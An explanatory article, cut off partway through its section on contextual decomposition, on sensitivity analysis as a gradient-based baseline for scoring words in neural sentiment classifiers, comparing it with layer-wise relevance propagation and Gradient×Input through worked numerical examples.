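# Sensitivity analysis as a baseline for explaining neural network predictions, and where it fails

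## What does it mean to explain a prediction by scoring words?

Sensitivity analysis (SA) is a method for explaining a neural network's prediction for a particular input. It scores each part of the input by how much a small change in that part would change the network's output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, list medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of mutagenicity among its scientific uses. When the input is a text, the parts are words. If a network labels a film review negative, for example, the scores are meant to show which words were responsible. Researchers who propose a new method for scoring words often use SA as the baseline, because it is simple and works on any network that has derivatives. It also has a poor reputation, because the words it picks out often do not express the sentiment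 being explained.

People want such explanations partly to check whether a network's high accuracy comes from an accident of the data. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes an image collection in which a copyright tag happened to accompany pictures of horses. Scoring the pixels revealed that the network was relying on the tag.

### From words to prediction scores

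A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a list of numbers called its embedding. In the movie-review classifier used in the best-known comparisons of SA with its rivals, each embedding has 60 numbers, so a ten-word sentence enters the network as 600 numbers. Training sets these numbers along with the network's other parameters. Montavon and colleagues give word embeddings as an example of a domain that people cannot interpret, unlike the words themselves.

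At the other end the network produces one number per class, the prediction score. The usual notation is f_c(x), where x is the whole sequence of embeddings and c is the class. A score can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

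Suppose the scores for very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive are −1, 0, 1, 3 and 2. The softmax then gives "positive" a probability of about 64% and "very positive" about 23%. Current classifiers often end with a softmax too. For example, the four sentiment models in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), all variants of the language model BERT, compute class scores for a text and then use softmax to convert them to probabilities.

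The methods compared in the main experiments mostly explain a class's score rather than its probability. The probability depends on the scores of all five classes, so a word can make "positive" more probable just by lowering the score for "very positive".

### What a gradient is, and how to get one

The partial derivative of the prediction score with respect to one of the 600 input numbers measures how fast the score changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. It is the change in the score divided by the change in the input, in the limit of tiny changes. A derivative of 2 means that the score rises twice as fast as the input, and a derivative of −2 means that it falls twice as fast as the input rises. The gradient is the list of all 600 partial derivatives for one sentence and one class.

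Nudging each number separately would mean rerunning the network 600 times. Backpropagation avoids this, and a network small enough to do by hand shows how. Let it multiply two inputs, s = 2 and g = 0.5, to get h = 1, and then multiply h by 4 to get a score of 4. Backpropagation starts from the score and goes towards the inputs, multiplying the derivatives of the individual steps:

- The score changes 4 times as fast as h.
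- h changes 0.5 times as fast as s, so the derivative for s is 4 × 0.5 = 2.
- h changes 2 times as fast as g, so the derivative for g is 4 × 2 = 8.

The calculations for both inputs used the first result, 4. Because of this reuse, one forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for any number of inputs.

Backpropagation is better known from training, where engineers use it to differentiate the error with respect to the network's weights and then adjust them. To explain a prediction, they keep the weights fixed and differentiate the prediction with respect to the input. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) makes this difference explicit.

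### Relevance, target class and heatmap

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) call the score that an explanation method gives to an input its relevance. It is meant to express how much the input matters for the classifier's decision for or against a class. Each of the 60 numbers in a word's embedding gets its own relevance, and their sum is the word's relevance. To get the individual values, sensitivity analysis (SA) squares the partial derivative, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction score back through the network and divides it up on the way.

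The user must first choose the target class, which is the class whose score the method will explain. It need not be the class that the classifier predicted. For example, one can ask which words support "very negative" in a sentence classified as positive, and the answer will usually differ from the one for "positive". Arras and colleagues (2017) used the true class as the target for their example sentences. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) recommended the predicted class for understanding single predictions, because it had given them more helpful explanations. Of the two, the predicted class is also the only one available for a new review without a label.

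The usual display is a heatmap, which shows the sentence with each word coloured by its relevance. In both papers, red means positive relevance and blue means negative. The 2017 paper scales the colours to the largest relevance in each sentence, so the same deep red may stand for quite different values in different sentences.

### What the score consists of, and what would change it

Montavon and colleagues use a network that detects cars to illustrate two questions a person looking at a heatmap may have: "what makes this image a car?" and what would make it more or less of a car. SA answers only the second. Its relevances add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score varies around the input, and not to the score itself.

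An input's contribution to a score can differ from the score's sensitivity to that input, even in very simple cases. Suppose the score is 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 4. The score is then 4.5, of which a contributes 0.5 and b contributes 4. But the derivative is 5 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b, so a small change to a shifts the score five times as much as the same change to b. Both measures are valid, but readers can easily mistake one for the other when they see a sentence with some words highlighted in red.

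Decomposition methods such as LRP are meant to break the score into the parts that make it up. Other methods measure how the score responds to a change in the input, and this can be done in more than one way. A derivative describes the effect of tiny changes, but a slightly altered embedding is usually no longer the embedding of any word. Blanking out a whole word is a much larger change, and its effect can be quite different.

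### The movie reviews and the classifier

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built it from 10,662 excerpts of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and described it in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). A parser split some excerpts into several sentences and broke every sentence into its grammatical phrases, producing 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. Most raters used only a handful of the positions, so the researchers merged the ratings into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The dataset has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing. The easier task of telling positive from negative excludes neutral sentences, which leaves 1,821 in the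 test set.

The phrase labels make the treebank useful for studying explanations. A classifier can learn from "good" and "not good" as separate examples, so it may learn how "not" changes a phrase's label.

The classifier, a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015). An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. In a plain recurrent network, the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through the sentence, so training favours the most recent words and gives little weight to the beginning. The LSTM counters this with a memory cell, whose content can pass from step to step almost unchanged.

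Three gates regulate the cell. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word, from that word's embedding and the previous hidden state, and by which it multiplies something else. With one number standing in for the whole list, the update at each word is:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new memory)

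The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the old memory is 2, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new content −0.8, the new memory is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state is about 0.62. A forget gate near 1 preserves the memory of earlier words, and an input gate near 0 keeps the current word out of the memory. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe the gates as designed to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. But the gates still depend on the words, so a word can affect the score by opening or closing a gate as well as by adding to the memory.

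A bidirectional model has two such networks, one that processes the words of the sentence in their normal order and one that processes them in reverse order. A final layer computes each of the five prediction scores as a weighted sum of the values in both networks' last hidden states.

Li and colleagues reported 48.8% accuracy on the five classes and 87.8% on positive versus negative. Arras and colleagues used the model Li's group released and measured 46.3% and 82.9% on full test sentences. These lower figures apply to the explanation experiments. They were ordinary for the time, as the best model in the 2013 treebank paper reached 45.7% and 85.4%. In 2019, a BERT-based model outperformed all earlier models on the five classes, and *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026) describes the gains since as very moderate. The five-class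 task is still in use, and *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) applies it to Gemma 4 31B, a recent language model.

The classifier assigns the wrong class to more than half of the test sentences, but among those that aren't neutral, it correctly identifies about five in six as positive or negative. Negating a negative word also has little effect on its prediction. When Arras, Osman and colleagues paired negations with negative words, the classifier labeled 81% of the resulting phrases negative, 18% very negative and only 1% neutral.

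### When a heatmap looks wrong

These errors matter because, as Arras, Osman and colleagues point out, a strange heatmap may result from a bad explanation method or from a classifier mistake that the method accurately reflects.

One of their examples is the sentence "it never fails to engage us", which is labeled very positive in the treebank but which the classifier put in a negative class. The LRP heatmap for the predicted class gave weight to "fails" and suggested that "never" had played no part, even though "never fails" is praise. The researchers then tried shorter versions. The classifier called "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so it could use "never" in some contexts. They guessed that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never" in the full sentence. If they are right, the heatmap accurately shows how the classifier misread the sentence. The shorter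 versions fit the guess but do not prove it, because the classifier may treat a word differently in each new context.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be convincing even when the prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model.

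They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only say whether the explanation looks right to them. The standard complaint about SA, that the highlighted words do not express the predicted sentiment, therefore by itself concerns only plausibility. It counts against the method's faithfulness only if the classifier did not rely on those words.

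It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to a network's reasons, because nobody can observe those reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, in which researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful. In their example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of movie reviews but not for answering questions. The common proxy for heatmaps is erasure. Researchers delete the words with the highest relevance and check whether the model's decision changes, or delete those with the lowest and check that it does not.

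## How does sensitivity analysis turn a gradient into a score for each word?

The gradient holds 60 derivatives for every word in the sentence. Sensitivity analysis (SA) reduces them to one number per word, in five steps:

1. Choose the target class c.
2. Run the sentence forward through the network to get the prediction score f_c(x).
3. Backpropagate from f_c(x) to the word embeddings, ignoring the scores of the other four classes.
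4. Square each derivative. This gives the relevance of a single input number, R_d = (∂f_c/∂x_d)².
5. For each word, add up the 60 relevances of its embedding.

If a word's derivatives were 0.3, −0.1 and 58 zeros, its relevance would be 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Squaring makes −0.1 count as much as 0.1 would, so no word can have a negative relevance.

The sum in step 5 is the squared length of the word's part of the gradient. The length is how much the score rises per unit of distance when the word's embedding shifts slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest. A word therefore ranks high if some small shift of its embedding would change the score a lot.

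The total for the sentence is, as mentioned earlier, the squared length of the whole gradient:

Σ_d R_d = ‖∇f_c(x)‖²

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, point out that this total is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the class. For example, if the last layer added a constant 10 to the score, every derivative, and so every relevance, would stay the same. If the layer doubled the score instead, the relevances would become four times as large.

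### A worked example: "a thrilling mess"

Take a toy classifier whose embeddings have only two numbers. Its score for "positive" is the sum over the words of w·x, with w = (2, −1). In other words, it takes twice the first number of each word minus the second, and adds up the results. The sentence is "a thrilling mess", with these embeddings:

- a = (0.1, 0.1)
- thrilling = (0.9, −0.2)
- mess = (−0.8, 0.6)

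The first numbers add up to 0.2 and the second numbers to 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1.

SA uses only the derivatives of the score. For each of the three words, "a", "thrilling" and "mess", the derivatives are 2 for the first number and −1 for the second. Squaring and adding them gives each word a relevance of 4 + 1 = 5. The total is 15, which is the squared length of the gradient (2, −1, 2, −1, 2, −1) and is unrelated to the score of −0.1.

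The derivatives of a linear function are its weights, so the calculation doesn't use the embeddings of the three words. Any other word in place of "mess" would also get 5, even one whose embedding was all zeros and which added nothing to the model's output.

The best-known justification of gradient scores for images also starts from a linear model. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) first considers a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and that function's weights are the network's derivatives. In the paper's linear model, each pixel has its own weight, so pixels can differ in importance. The toy text classifier applies the same two weights to every word, so its derivatives show that the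 first number of an embedding matters more than the second, but not which word matters more.

Words do get different relevances in the LSTM, because the network multiplies values that depend on the words. In the two-input network used earlier to explain backpropagation, the score was 4 × s × g, with s = 2 and g = 0.5. The derivatives were 2 for s and 8 for g, which SA squares to get relevances of 4 and 64. The derivative for s is 4 × g and the derivative for g is 4 × s, so each input's relevance depends on the value of the other. Likewise, a word's relevance in a sentence can depend heavily on the words around it.

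### Variants, and which of them change the ranking

Papers that report "gradient" or "saliency" scores do not all use the same formula. Some differences change the scores but not how the words rank, while others can change the ranking too.

When each input is a single number, the absolute value of the derivative ranks the inputs in the same order as its square. Squaring concentrates the colour in a heatmap on the top few inputs. In the small network, s gets a quarter of the relevance of g with absolute values and a sixteenth with squares.

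The choice matters more once each word has many derivatives, because there are several ways to pool them. The L2 norm is the square root of SA's sum of squares. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and a third option is to keep only the largest absolute value. Three invented words with two derivatives each are enough to make the methods disagree:

| Word | Derivatives | Sum of squares (SA) | L2 norm | L1 norm | Maximum |
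|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0 | 25 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4, 4 | 32 | 5.7 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 3, 3 | 18 | 4.2 | 6 | 3 |

SA and the L2 norm both give the order B, A, C. The L1 norm gives B, C, A, and the maximum gives A, B, C. Each method corresponds to a different kind of small change to the embedding. The maximum is the fastest rise in the score when only one number in the embedding may change. The L1 norm is the fastest rise when all the numbers may change by the same small amount, and the L2 norm is the fastest rise when the total distance the embedding moves is limited. None of these is obviously the right one for a word, since people don't edit sentences by making small changes to embeddings.

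Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum over the three colour channels of each pixel. Li and colleagues did not pool in their sentiment heatmaps, which have a row for each word and a cell for each of the 60 dimensions. In a separate experiment, with a network that reproduces its input sentence, they averaged the saliency over the 1,000 dimensions of each word. This average of absolute values ranks words in the same order as the L1 norm, because every word has the same number of dimensions. The two papers by Arras and colleagues square the partial derivatives and sum them for each word.

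In their 2016 paper, Arras and colleagues also tried the L2 norm without squaring. This could not affect their deletion test, which removes words in order of relevance, because squaring preserves the order. But it did affect another experiment, in which they represented each newsgroup post as the sum of its word embeddings, weighted by relevance, and plotted the posts in two dimensions. The squared norm separated the topics about as well as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did, while the unsquared norm produced dense, partly overlapping clusters.

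Another choice is whether to differentiate the score or the probability. The derivative of the softmax probability is

∂P_c/∂x_d = P_c × (∂f_c/∂x_d − Σ_k P_k × ∂f_k/∂x_d)

The factor P_c in front is the same for every word, so it affects only the scale. But the sum in the brackets includes the derivatives of all five scores, which can change the ranking. In the earlier example, "positive" had a probability of about 64% and "very positive" about 23%. Suppose that one input number raises the scores of both these classes at a rate of 1, and that another raises only the score of "positive", at a rate of 0.5. If SA is applied to the score, the first input gets a relevance of 1 and the second 0.25. If it is applied to the probability, the derivatives are about 0.08 and 0.12, so the second input gets the higher relevance, because the first mostly raises two competing classes together.

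A classifier with two classes and a single score usually computes the probability P with the sigmoid function, whose derivative is P × (1 − P). Taking the gradient of P instead of the score therefore multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which doesn't change the ranking of the words.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score to the probability because the score concerns only that class. They gave this reason for a different technique, which generates an image that maximises the network's output for a class, and reported that using the probability made the images less clear. Their saliency maps also use the score. In the paper by Li and colleagues, the formula uses the class score, but the description of the sentiment heatmaps mentions the derivative of the loss, the error measure used in training. If they used the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability,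 its derivatives rank the inputs in the same order as those of the probability.

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), one of the first papers to use gradients on text, departs further from SA. It differentiates with respect to the word itself instead of its embedding. To do this, it treats the embedding lookup as multiplying the embedding of the word that is present by 1 and that of every other word in the vocabulary by 0. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's gradient and its embedding. Other papers call this product Gradient×Input, and its absolute value is the word's saliency. The 2016 paper by Arras and colleagues lists this method under "gradient magnitude", but its ranking can be quite different from SA's because the formula includes the embedding. In the toy example, it would not give all three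 words the same relevance.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians also use the name for global, variance-based sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs over their whole ranges and divides the variance of the output among them. SA as described here instead uses the derivatives at one input.

For that version, both papers by Arras and colleagues cite two works with roots in ecology. The older is *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, 1995). Two of the three researchers worked in a quantitative biology group in Toulouse, but the paper contains no ecological data and does not try to explain predictions. It is about overfitting, in which a network learns the noise in its training data. The researchers reasoned that such a network would be very sensitive to small changes in the input, so they added up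 the squared length of the gradient over all training examples and looked for networks with a low total.

To test this, Dimopoulos and colleagues trained a network 50 times from random starting weights on each of four tasks: a sine curve and a bell curve, with and without added noise. The correlation between the total and the error on new data ranged from 0.09 to 0.87. An index that also used second derivatives did better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.96. SA divides this same total among the words, but in these tests a large total suggested that the network would do poorly on new data.

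*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compares seven ways of measuring how much each input contributes to a neural network's prediction. The network predicted the density of brown trout nests from features of the habitat. They judged partial derivatives the most useful method because it gave the most complete results. Perturbing the inputs ranked the features well but lacked stability. The judgement rests on a single dataset, and more complete results are not necessarily more correct. The approach remains in use for such models. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, Portela González and Muñoz San Roque, 2022) presents a software package that uses partial derivatives to measure the importance of a network's input variables.

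Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, applied gradients to single predictions. They objected that most methods of the time described a feature's importance across a whole dataset, although different features may determine the labels of different examples. They differentiated the class probability with respect to each feature and kept the sign of each derivative. On measurements of iris flowers, the signs showed that one species had smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and another had larger ones. Squared derivatives would have shown that petal size mattered in both cases, but not in which direction.

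Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to large image classifiers, using a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. In a 2013 competition to locate objects in images, they used the most salient pixels in their saliency maps as the starting point for outlining the object. They got 46.4% of the images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained to locate objects. Their network had learned only from image labels, so the maps evidently contained information about where the objects were.

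The first experiments on text were also encouraging. Denil and colleagues used their version of the method to score the sentences in film reviews and kept the highest-scoring quarter of each review. A separate, simpler classifier got 82.9% of these extracts right, compared with 83.0% of full reviews and 74.9% of extracts made from randomly chosen sentences. In 2015, Li and colleagues produced their heatmaps for the movie-review classifier that Arras and colleagues used two years later to compare SA with LRP.

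### Why it became the baseline

SA takes little computation because a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every word. Explaining all five classes takes one forward pass and five backward passes, however long the sentence is, whereas blanking out each word in turn takes an extra forward pass for every word. SA also needs no further training and no labels showing which words or pixels are important.

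Sensitivity analysis has nothing left to tune once the researcher has chosen a formula and a target class. LRP, by contrast, has a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.01 in the 2016 paper and 0.001 in the 2017 one. Its user must also decide how to treat the constants that a network adds at each layer.

SA requires a model with derivatives. Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flower according to the most similar flowers in the training data, so its output jumps abruptly from one label to another. They fitted a smooth model to the classifier's labels and differentiated that instead. This method requires tuning the amount of smoothing, and the explanation is only as accurate as the smooth model's match to the classifier.

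Neural networks for text rarely need such a detour, because the software that trains them already computes derivatives through every layer. This made SA easy to apply to new architectures. SA needed no changes for the LSTM, but Arras and colleagues (2017) had to propose a new rule before LRP could handle the multiplications by the gates.

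## How do decomposition methods score the same words?

Sensitivity analysis (SA) gave "a", "thrilling" and "mess" the same relevance because it doesn't measure how much each word adds to the score. Decomposition methods divide the score itself among the words. The movie-review experiments usually compare SA with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

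### Conservation

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron in the network, not just to the inputs. Its basic requirement is that the relevances in each layer add up to the same total, the prediction score:

f_c(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (inputs)

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out, so the total entering the circuit equals the total leaving it. In the network, each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from above, and it passes all of that relevance down to the neurons that feed it.

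Bach and colleagues use a linear model to show that conservation alone does not determine the relevances. The same is true of the toy classifier, whose score for "positive" was the sum, over the words, of twice the first number of each embedding minus the second. The two numbers of "a" contribute 0.2 and −0.1 to the score, those of "thrilling" 1.8 and 0.2, and those of "mess" −1.6 and −0.6. If each word's relevance is the sum of its two contributions, the relevances are 0.1, 2.0 and −2.2, which add up to the score of −0.1.

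One could also divide the −0.1 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the six contributions. The words then get about −0.007, −0.044 and −0.049, which also add up to −0.1, but "thrilling" now counts against "positive" almost as much as "mess" does. Every input gets the same sign as the score, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems.

### The basic rule

A neuron usually computes a weighted sum of the neurons below it, plus a constant called the bias:

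z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j

It then applies an activation function such as tanh. LRP passes relevance back through the activation function unchanged and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. The share that neuron i receives from neuron j is

R_i←j = (z_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

The whole procedure takes four steps:

1. Run the sentence forward through the network and store the value of every neuron.
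2. Set the relevance of the target class's output to f_c(x) and that of the other outputs to zero.
3. Go down one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance by the rule and adding up the shares that each lower neuron receives.
4. At the bottom, add up the relevances of the numbers in each word's embedding.

The toy classifier has one layer. Its sum z_j and its starting relevance R_j are both −0.1, so they cancel, and each input's relevance equals its contribution to the sum. LRP therefore gives "a" 0.1, "thrilling" 2.0 and "mess" −2.2. Unlike SA, LRP distinguishes the word that supports "positive" from the word that opposes it.

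The rule has a weakness when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, and the inputs receive 500 times and −499 times the neuron's relevance. The ε-rule limits this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the size of the denominator:

R_i←j = z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j

The sign makes ε push the denominator away from zero, whether the denominator is positive or negative. With ε = 0.01, the two inputs receive 250 times and −249.5 times the relevance, which add up to only half of it. In the toy example, the same ε would shrink every word's relevance by about 9%, because the score is close to zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), which applies LRP to newer networks, calls the value of ε "kind of arbitrary".

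Biases also take part of the relevance. Suppose that a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −1, its bias is 2, and both its sum and its relevance are 4. Without a stabiliser, the inputs get 3 and −1, and the bias absorbs the other 2. In their LSTM paper, Arras and colleagues (2017) let the biases absorb relevance by default, so the word scores add up only approximately to the prediction score. They also tried dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs, which here would give each input 1 more, for relevances of 4 and 0. The total is then exact, but the second input's score no longer shows that its contribution was negative. Their formula also divides the stabiliser, ε, equally among the inputs, so it absorbs no relevance.

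### Dividing relevance between a gate and its signal

The basic rule covers sums, but an LSTM also multiplies each gate by another value, the signal. The product can't be split into a separate contribution from each factor, because it is zero if either factor is zero.

Arras and colleagues (2017) assign all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate's value already determined how much of the signal got through in the forward pass, and so how much relevance the product receives from above. In the earlier memory-cell example, the new memory was 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, where 1.8 came from the old memory and −0.4 from the new content. If the new memory has a relevance of 1.4, the basic rule gives 1.8 to the first product and −0.4 to the second. The old memory then gets the 1.8, the new content gets the −0.4, and both gates get nothing. If the forget gate had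 been 0.1 instead of 0.9, the first product would have been 0.2, and the old memory would have had a much smaller share.

The relevance of the old memory goes to earlier words. The relevance of the new content goes partly to the current word's embedding and partly to the previous hidden state, and through that state to earlier words. But a word receives no relevance for its effect on the gates, so if "not" lowered the score only by closing a gate on "good", "not" would receive zero relevance.

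Arras, Osman and colleagues compared this rule with three others:

- The proportional rule divides the relevance in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal.
- The absolute-value rule uses the sizes of the two values and ignores their signs.
- The half-and-half rule gives each factor half.

In the small network used earlier, the score was 4 × s × g, where s is the signal and g is the gate. If s = 2 and g = 0.5, the product has a relevance of 4. If s = −2 and g stays the same, the relevance is −4.

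| Rule | Gate, when signal = 2 | Signal = 2 | Gate, when signal = −2 | Signal = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.33 | −5.33 |
| Absolute value | 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Half and half | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Relevance is conserved in every row. The proportional rule becomes erratic when the gate and the signal nearly cancel, even though their product is unremarkable. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.49, the sum is 0.01, so the gate gets 50 times the relevance being distributed and the signal gets −49 times. For this reason, Arras, Osman and colleagues add a stabiliser to that rule too. Of the four rules, giving all the relevance to the signal did best in their tests, and "LRP for an LSTM" below means LRP with this rule.

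### The rules are design choices

The network determines the prediction score but not how to divide it among the input words. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and say that different algorithms may satisfy those constraints and give different results.

Several rules are in use even for an ordinary sum. One family, the αβ-rules, treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Montavon and colleagues, α times the relevance goes to the positive contributions and −β times the relevance to the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Take a neuron with inputs that contribute 3 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 2. The basic rule gives the inputs 3 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 2 and 0, and with α = 2 and β = 1, they get 4 and −2. All three pairs add up to 2, but they differ in how much negative evidence they show, if any.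 *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) also notes that the interchangeable rules differ in how sparse the explanations are and how much negative evidence they contain.

Each rule also relies on assumptions about the data. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) showed that the basic rule implicitly assumes noise-free data in which every direction of the input is informative. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits, the rule's heatmaps got worse.

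Montavon and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for one image network, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable for a deeper one. If neither setting gives satisfactory heatmaps, they advise trying more rules and keeping the one that does best in a deletion test. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule, but it gives LRP an advantage if researchers later use the same test to compare it with SA, which has no rule to choose.

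### Gradient×Input, a halfway case

Gradient×Input, as mentioned earlier, multiplies each derivative by the input value, where SA squares it:

R_d = (∂f_c/∂x_d) × x_d

Montavon and colleagues describe an input as relevant in this sense if it is present and the model reacts to it. For the first number of "thrilling", multiplying the derivative, 2, by the value, 0.9, gives a relevance of 1.8. The three words score 0.1, 2.0 and −2.2, the same as with LRP.

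The match extends to some deep networks. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and the paper by Kindermans and colleagues both give a proof, which works down from the output. Write D_j for the derivative of the prediction score with respect to z_j, and suppose that LRP and Gradient×Input agree at this layer, so that R_j = z_j × D_j. They do agree at the output, where the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1 and the relevance is the score. Without a stabiliser, the basic rule then gives the neurons one layer down

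R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) × z_j D_j = z_i × Σ_j w_ij D_j

The z_j cancel. By the chain rule, the remaining sum is the derivative of the score with respect to z_i, so R_i is again the derivative times z_i. This also holds with biases, as long as they receive their own share of the relevance.

The activation functions are the other part of the proof. LRP passes relevance through them unchanged, while backpropagation multiplies the derivative by the slope of the function. If φ is the activation function, the two methods continue to agree only if

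φ(z) / z = φ′(z)

This holds for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both sides are 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The network can also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, provided that LRP gives that value all the relevance. So Gradient×Input equals LRP if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max-pooling and LRP uses the ε-rule with ε = 0. If the network also has no biases, the relevances add up exactly to the prediction score.

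The ε-rule and Gradient×Input still give similar scores when the stabiliser, ε, is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied the ε-rule to a ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard set of chaotic equations. The scores resembled those of Gradient×Input but were smoother because ε was fairly large, at 0.1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* recommends computing the rule for linear layers through Gradient×Input, which needs no stabiliser because it involves no division.

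An LSTM breaks the conditions in several places, including its use of tanh. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP is Gradient×Input with each slope φ′(z) replaced by the ratio φ(z)/z. For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2, tanh outputs about 0.96, so the ratio is about 0.48, while the slope is about 0.07. LRP therefore passes back nearly seven times as much as Gradient×Input at that neuron.

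The gates use the sigmoid function, which outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio of its output to its input becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful explanations for networks with sigmoid activations, and suspected that this ratio was the reason. The LSTM rule of Arras and colleagues avoids the problem by giving the gates no relevance. An LSTM uses sigmoids only to compute its gates, so no relevance passes back through a sigmoid.

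The multiplications are another obstacle. For the score 4 × s × g, with s = 2 and g = 0.5, the derivatives with respect to s and g are 2 and 8. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by its input, so s and g each get a relevance of 4. The total is 8, twice the score, because the method assigns the whole product to both factors. LRP for LSTMs instead treats the gate g as a constant, so s gets 4 and g gets 0.

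This detail has affected published comparisons. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation through the products when they computed LRP for recurrent networks. Arras, Osman and colleagues object that this violates conservation, so the LRP results are inconclusive. They also reject the claim in earlier papers that LRP and Gradient×Input are simply equivalent.

### Contextual decomposition

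A score for each word cannot show whether "not" and "good" acted separately or together. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed contextual decomposition (CD) to score phrases as well as words in an LSTM. It works forwards through the sentence, where LRP works backwards. For a chosen word or phrase, it splits every hidden state and every memory into two parts:

hidden state h_t = β_t + γ_t

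β comes only from the phrase, and γ comes from everything else, including the phrase's interactions with other words. Both start at zero, and β stays at zero until the phrase begins. CD goes through the LSTM's calculations at each word.

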